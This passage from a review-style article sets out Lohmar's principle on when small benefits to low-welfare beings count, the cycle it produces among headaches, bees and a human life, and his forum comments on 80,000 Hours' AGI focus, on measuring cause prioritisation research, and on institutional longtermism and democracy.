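These are the four verdicts Lohmar wants. If absolute size alone mattered, only the headaches against the bee would count. If relative size alone mattered, those headaches would not count, but the human lives and the bees' lives would.

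The principle does not settle how much a relevant benefit weighs. If we add up relevant benefits by absolute size, it takes more than 100,000 bees to outweigh one person. The principle also has an implication that Lohmar does not discuss. A small comfort worth 0.1 to a bee is only a fifth as large as a headache, but it makes up a tenth of the bee's range, while saving a human life makes up half of the person's range. The comfort is therefore relevant, and if we add benefits in the same way, we should let the person die to provide more than 500,000 such comforts. This is harder to accept than letting the person die to save bees' lives.

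On the other hand, the principle helps with a case from the forum post *Partial aggregation's utility monster*. A doctor can either spare some patients days of torture or cure the slightly blurry morning vision of another being, who will live for 100 trillion years. The blurry mornings add up to so large a burden over such a life that each patient's torture is tiny in comparison, and partial aggregation seems to favour the being over any number of patients. But clear mornings are a minor benefit relative to what such a long life can contain, so the torture would probably count on Lohmar's view.

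Lohmar leaves open what we should measure benefits against. He thinks the range of welfare for a species matters only as a guide to the individual's own range, which a chronic illness may reduce. He accepts that headaches would be relevant to a human life if the people who had them were so severely disabled that relief was significant compared with any welfare they could ever have. The case of people who have a normal capacity for welfare but happen to be very badly off is less clear. If actual welfare is the right measure, their headaches could also be relevant to a human life.

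### Headaches, bees and a human life in a circle

The four verdicts are hard to reconcile. Headaches can outweigh bees' lives, and bees' lives can outweigh a human life, but headaches cannot outweigh a human life. Suppose, with the same numbers, that we can do only one of three things: save one person (50,000), save 200,000 bees (100,000 in total) or relieve a million headaches (500,000 in total). We should save the bees rather than the person, relieve the headaches rather than save the bees, and save the person rather than relieve the headaches. Whichever option we choose, we should have chosen another. Lohmar does not mention such cycles in the article.

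Cycles are a well-known difficulty for partial aggregation. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, discusses a version with one life, 100 serious injuries and a million headaches. That cycle depends on an injury of intermediate size, and a stricter standard of relevance can break it, although a longer chain of injuries may restore it. No standard can break Lohmar's cycle, because the bee's life exactly matches the headache in absolute size and the human life in relative size. His principle therefore makes the problem somewhat worse.

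Defenders of partial aggregation have several answers. Voorhoeve would test every claim against the strongest competing claim in the whole choice. On his view, the headaches then don't count because a human life is at stake, and we should save the bees. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with cycles fails.

Mann objects to Voorhoeve's rule with a choice between saving one life, preventing 1,000 serious injuries, and preventing 999 serious injuries plus a million headaches. Under the rule, the headaches don't count, so one should prevent the 1,000 injuries. But either 999 or 1,000 serious injuries outweigh the life, so it seems that the headaches should decide between the last two options.

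Mann instead compares the options in pairs. If each option loses to another, he holds that we should choose the one that counts for most against the option that beats it. In Lohmar's case, the person's life counts for 50,000 against the bees, the bees count for 100,000 against the headaches, and the headaches count for nothing against the person, so Mann's rule also selects the bees. Campbell Brown would permit all three options, including relieving the headaches while someone dies, which partial aggregation was supposed to rule out.

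Saving the bees has an odd consequence, which Alastair Norcross pointed out and Liao and Lim retell. If the person dies while we are on our way to the bees, we should turn round and relieve the headaches instead, even though we were not going to save that person. Liao and Lim's threshold prevents both the cycle and this change of plan, but to accept it Lohmar would have to give up one of his verdicts. If bees' lives lie above the threshold, no number of headaches can outweigh one bee, and if they lie below it, no number of bees can outweigh a person.

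Mann's rule seems the best fit for Lohmar, since it keeps every verdict about choices between two options and also gives an answer when there are three. People who aggregate without limits avoid the cycle, and to them it is obvious that enough bees can outweigh a human life, but they also have to accept that enough headaches can. Lohmar takes unlimited aggregation seriously but does not rely on it.

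### Responses and caveats

There is no known reply to the article in an academic journal. The only direct response found is an August 2025 post on the personal blog of Pratyush Chaudhuri, who gives the wrong journal for the article and calls its proposal "superficial but rather vacuous". The proposal is not vacuous, because Lohmar's principle changes which benefits count and can change what we ought to do.

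Lohmar calls his conclusion "very preliminary" and says that the arguments from fairness and empathy are "by no means knock-down arguments". In 2023 he had written more confidently about statistical lives. He admits that the combined principle is less simple than either of its parts, and that someone may yet find a principle that justifies human priority and also gives the right answer about the high-welfare species.

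His conclusion also concerns only what is possible in principle. He thinks we might have to conclude that we should donate to help farmed salmon rather than people in extreme poverty, but calls this "far from certain". One complication is the non-identity problem, since large improvements in living conditions will usually change which animals come to exist. Lohmar warns against overstating this problem, since measures against climate change also affect which humans will exist.

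## Comments on how effective altruists should set priorities

Lohmar's comments on the Effective Altruism Forum also deal with cause prioritisation, the comparison of whole problem areas to decide where resources should go. He has argued about the focus of a careers organisation, how to count research on priorities, and whether longtermist institutions can be democratic. Each comment is at most a few paragraphs long, and in the first two discussions he softened his position after others replied.

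### Should 80,000 Hours advise on every cause?

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bowerman (2025) wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now planned to do almost no research on careers unrelated to AI. Its old articles would stay online, and its job board would still list other jobs but be more selective about them.

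Two days later, Lohmar posted "a simple argument" against the change under Bowerman's post:

1. At least one effective altruist organisation should give career advice across causes.
2. If there should be such an organisation, 80,000 Hours should be one.
3. So 80,000 Hours should give career advice across causes.

To support the first premise, he said that effective altruists want to do the most good overall, not just within one cause. For instance, an adviser who covers only biosecurity cannot tell a client whether to work on biosecurity at all. To support the second, he cited the experience, reputation and published work that 80,000 Hours had built up as a general adviser. He asked which premise the organisation rejected, but the replies came from other forum users.

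One of them, Jason, used an argument of the same form to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that 80,000 Hours should focus on AI because at least one organisation should give excellent advice on AI risk right now, and 80,000 Hours may be the only one that can do so quickly. To choose between the two conclusions, he suggested that someone who accepts both arguments ask which need matters more over the next one to three years, and which gap another organisation could fill more easily.

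Lohmar had anticipated a similar objection to his second premise. If 80,000 Hours advises on every cause, it gives up some of the good it could do as an AI specialist. But he thought its history and brand suited it better to the general role, and that this plausibly decided the matter.

The brand is less decisive than Lohmar suggests, because it is valuable for AI advice too. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours said that one reason against a separate AI website was the work of building a new audience. Lohmar's argument also depends on the claim that the brand would lose much of its value if it became narrower. One commenter in the thread offers some anecdotal support for this. He had found effective altruism through the general site, later donated mostly to AI causes, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers.

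It is also unclear who else could take over the general role. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted advice across causes to exist but said that his organisation did not have the staff to provide it. He suggested Probably Good, a smaller careers organisation.

Another user, Larks, pointed out that 80,000 Hours had never covered opera or beach cleanups. Larks said that being neutral between causes means being willing to support any cause if the evidence suggests it is the best, and 80,000 Hours thought that the evidence favoured AI safety. On 25 March, Lohmar replied that he liked the decision best when Larks put it this way. He said that if the organisation had compared careers impartially and found that the most cost-effective ones were all related to AI, it was still neutral "in the important sense". He would have preferred it to announce that it had updated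 its beliefs about careers, since he had not been sure whether this was the only reason for the new strategy.

Larks's point answers the charge of bias, but some people may still need broad advice. Bowerman wrote that even among people trying to maximise their impact, not everyone should work on AI. The others still have to choose between causes, so Lohmar could keep his first premise while accepting that 80,000 Hours chose its focus impartially. Lohmar takes no position in his comments on when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

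### How many causes are there?

Another forum post from 2025, co-written by David Moss, estimates how much of the movement's research on priorities compares causes. It divides this research into three tasks. Cause prioritisation ranks whole causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Within-cause prioritisation ranks projects in a single cause, such as two ways of preventing malaria. Cross-cause prioritisation ranks individual projects from different causes, such as a malaria programme and a campaign for farmed chickens.

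Moss and his co-authors considered three causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. They estimated how many full-time researchers ten organisations devoted to each kind of prioritisation. About 198 ranked projects within a cause, fewer than 20 ranked causes, and about four ranked projects across causes. Cause prioritisation therefore made up 8.8 per cent of the total, which Lohmar gives as 8 per cent. Moss and his co-authors concluded that the movement "may well be radically misallocating" its research on priorities.

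Lohmar objected that the percentages depend on how finely we divide causes. Research on whether to help farmed or wild animals is within-cause prioritisation if animal welfare is one cause, but cause prioritisation if farmed and wild animals are separate causes. If there were one all-inclusive cause, all research would be within-cause. If we keep dividing, we may reach causes so narrow that they are just projects. Lohmar's comments are undated, but their place in his forum profile suggests that they are the latest of the three discussions.

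Moss replied that a finer division might not change much, because researchers who compare plant-based meat with corporate campaigns are still not comparing either with nuclear security. He also thought that ranking causes and ranking projects call for different methods. We can estimate the cost-effectiveness of a particular project for animals but not of "animals" as a whole, so ranking broad causes depends more on abstract argument. This difference shrinks as causes become narrower.

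Lohmar answered with a case that almost everyone would call cause prioritisation, the choice between helping present people and helping people in the far future. Both belong to a broader cause, human welfare. Nearly any two causes fall under a broader one, so cause prioritisation cannot require comparing causes that have no broader cause in common.

He also used a list of causes from a post by William MacAskill, who wants effective altruists to work on many more problems raised by AI. The list includes AI safety, the character and welfare of AI systems, their economic and political rights, AI-driven persuasion, the use of AI to improve reasoning and coordination, and the risk of coups by people using AI. Ranking these problems would be cause prioritisation if we treat each as a separate cause, and within-cause prioritisation if we group them all under "AI".

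Moss called the example of present and future people "great" and agreed there was a real tension, but he distinguished the work of one researcher from that of the whole movement. He said a study of farmed and wild animals may contribute to a comparison of all causes, but if nobody looks beyond animals, the movement has stopped looking for the best cause. Lohmar agreed, and compared the researchers to employees who each do a narrow task while the company makes the whole product. He added that some people should still compare all causes.

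In the end, Lohmar thought the post's results were "probably rather robust". Much of the research already takes broad causes like these three for granted, and he thought little work was done at the levels between those causes and specific projects. We could therefore read the figure as the share of research done at about that level of generality, whichever causes the research compares. He still wanted someone to repeat the count with about 15 causes.

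Such a recount could matter because GovAI, which studies security threats from AI, accounts for 32 of the within-cause researchers. If half of them were comparing problems like those on MacAskill's list, a finer division would raise the share of cause prioritisation from about 9 to 16 per cent, though most of the research would still be within causes. The recount would also affect 80,000 Hours. The post counted its five researchers as within-cause because of the move to AI, although three had previously been ranking causes.

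The figure depends even more on one institute, GPI, which accounts for 15.8 of the fewer than 20 researchers counted under cause prioritisation. Yet the post says that GPI generally did not compare causes. Without GPI, the share falls to about 2 per cent. GPI has now closed, so the post's claim that few people compare causes is probably truer now than when it appeared, even if the figure of 8 or 9 per cent was never precise.

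### From partial rankings to a full one

Moss doubted that separate groups' rankings could be combined to compare all causes. If one group ranks wild animals above farmed animals and another ranks AI safety above biosecurity, we still don't know how wild animals compare with biosecurity. The groups may not estimate cost-effectiveness, or they may measure it in different units. One may require strong evidence while the other accepts a small chance of a large benefit.

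Lohmar replied that the rankings should overlap. If farmed animals have priority over present people, and wild animals have priority over farmed animals, then wild animals have priority over present people, because the relation is transitive. Nobody has to compare wild animals and people directly.

Overlapping rankings can save a lot of work. Fifteen causes form 105 pairs, but we can find the best one with 14 comparisons if we always compare the winner so far with the next cause. However, at least one of those comparisons has to be between humans and animals. These are the hardest to make, and overlap reduces their number without making them easier. Another commenter on the post noted that when we compare two campaigns for chickens, it makes no difference whether a chicken counts for a hundredth of a human or nearly as much as one. When we compare chickens with people, it can decide the result.

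The method also fails if the rankings use different standards. If one ranks farmed animals above people because the evidence is better, and the other ranks wild animals above farmed animals because more of them suffer, the two together don't show that wild animals rank above people. Lohmar's own principle for low-welfare species also leads to the cycle of headaches, bees and a human life, so someone who accepts it cannot simply assume that moral priorities are transitive.

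In a comment on MacAskill's post, Lohmar argued that finding out which causes are best should be especially valuable if the number of promising ones has grown from about five to 10 or 20. He thought MacAskill would agree, but that the post emphasized investing in the new causes more than investigating them. There is more to compare, since five causes form 10 pairs and 20 form 190. But research takes time, and waiting for a ranking does harm if some of the problems are urgent.

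Lohmar has defended critical work in philosophy. Replying to someone who seemed to value essays on longtermism mainly for their new ideas, he wrote that without criticism there would be too many ideas and no way to tell the good from the bad. He added that mediocre new ideas are easier to publish in philosophy than good objections.

### Longtermist institutions and democracy

Institutional longtermism is the view that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when we design governments, laws and other institutions. Schmidt and Barrett defend this view, and Gregory and Maheshwari reply that it is incompatible with democracy. Their undated forum post is probably from 2025, because it gives the US Constitution's age as 238 years.

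They argue that longtermist institutions need five features. Voters must be unable to abolish them or reverse their decisions, experts must have authority over policy, officials must be protected from public pressure, and the interests of future people must prevail over those of people alive now. Democracy, by contrast, requires regular elections, policies that later majorities can change, officials who answer to the people they govern, and a future that remains open to political choice.

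Gregory and Maheshwari then replace the democratic features with longtermist ones and ask whether the result is still a democracy. For example, if in 2025 we require a 90 per cent majority for any change to rules on AI safety, citizens in 2075 will still have to follow the rules even if most of them disagree. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that democracies can plan ahead, for instance when they build infrastructure or protect the environment. But they claim that even a moderate form of institutional longtermism requires all five features.

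In his reply, Lohmar said he had not yet read every passage carefully. His main objection was that these features are desirable from a purely longtermist point of view but not required. A policy that a smaller majority could overturn would still have long-term value. People who care only about animals might also like animal welfare laws that 90 per cent of voters could not change, but this does not make concern for animals undemocratic.

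He suspected that Gregory and Maheshwari had in mind a very extreme view on which every institution should serve the far future as well as possible. He said that even Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism concerns only how best to use some additional resources, given what everyone else is already doing. It does not imply that we should spend everything, or even half, on the far future. Institutional longtermism could likewise require only a share of public resources, say 10 per cent, and leave the rest to democratic decisions.

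Gregory and Maheshwari have no known answer to this, but their post suggests one. In a recession, politicians will be tempted to cut a programme that may not produce benefits for decades. The money is safe only if a simple majority cannot take back the 10 per cent, and that restriction would bring back the conflict with democracy on a smaller scale.

Lohmar's first point helps here, because a programme can do good even if it does not last. Suppose a fund for preventing pandemics has a 5 per cent chance each year of being abolished by parliament. It has a little over a one in three chance of surviving for 20 years, which may be long enough to develop vaccines and build laboratories. It has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a century, so it would be a poor way to pay for anything that takes that long. Longtermists therefore have a reason to want some protection for their projects,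 but they can still support institutions that lack it.

The 10 per cent figure is only an example, and Lohmar gives no argument for stopping there. If future people outnumber us by as much as longtermists think, their interests might seem to justify a much larger share. A longtermist could reply that the best opportunities to help them will run out as spending rises. The share at which that happens is an empirical matter, and it might be well above or below 10 per cent.

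Lohmar also gave a longtermist reason to leave important political decisions to future people. They will probably know better than we do how to improve the long-term future, for instance because forecasting will have improved. This counts against binding them to our policies, something Gregory and Maheshwari also want to avoid. It does not count against reducing existential risk now, because future people can make these decisions only if they come to exist.
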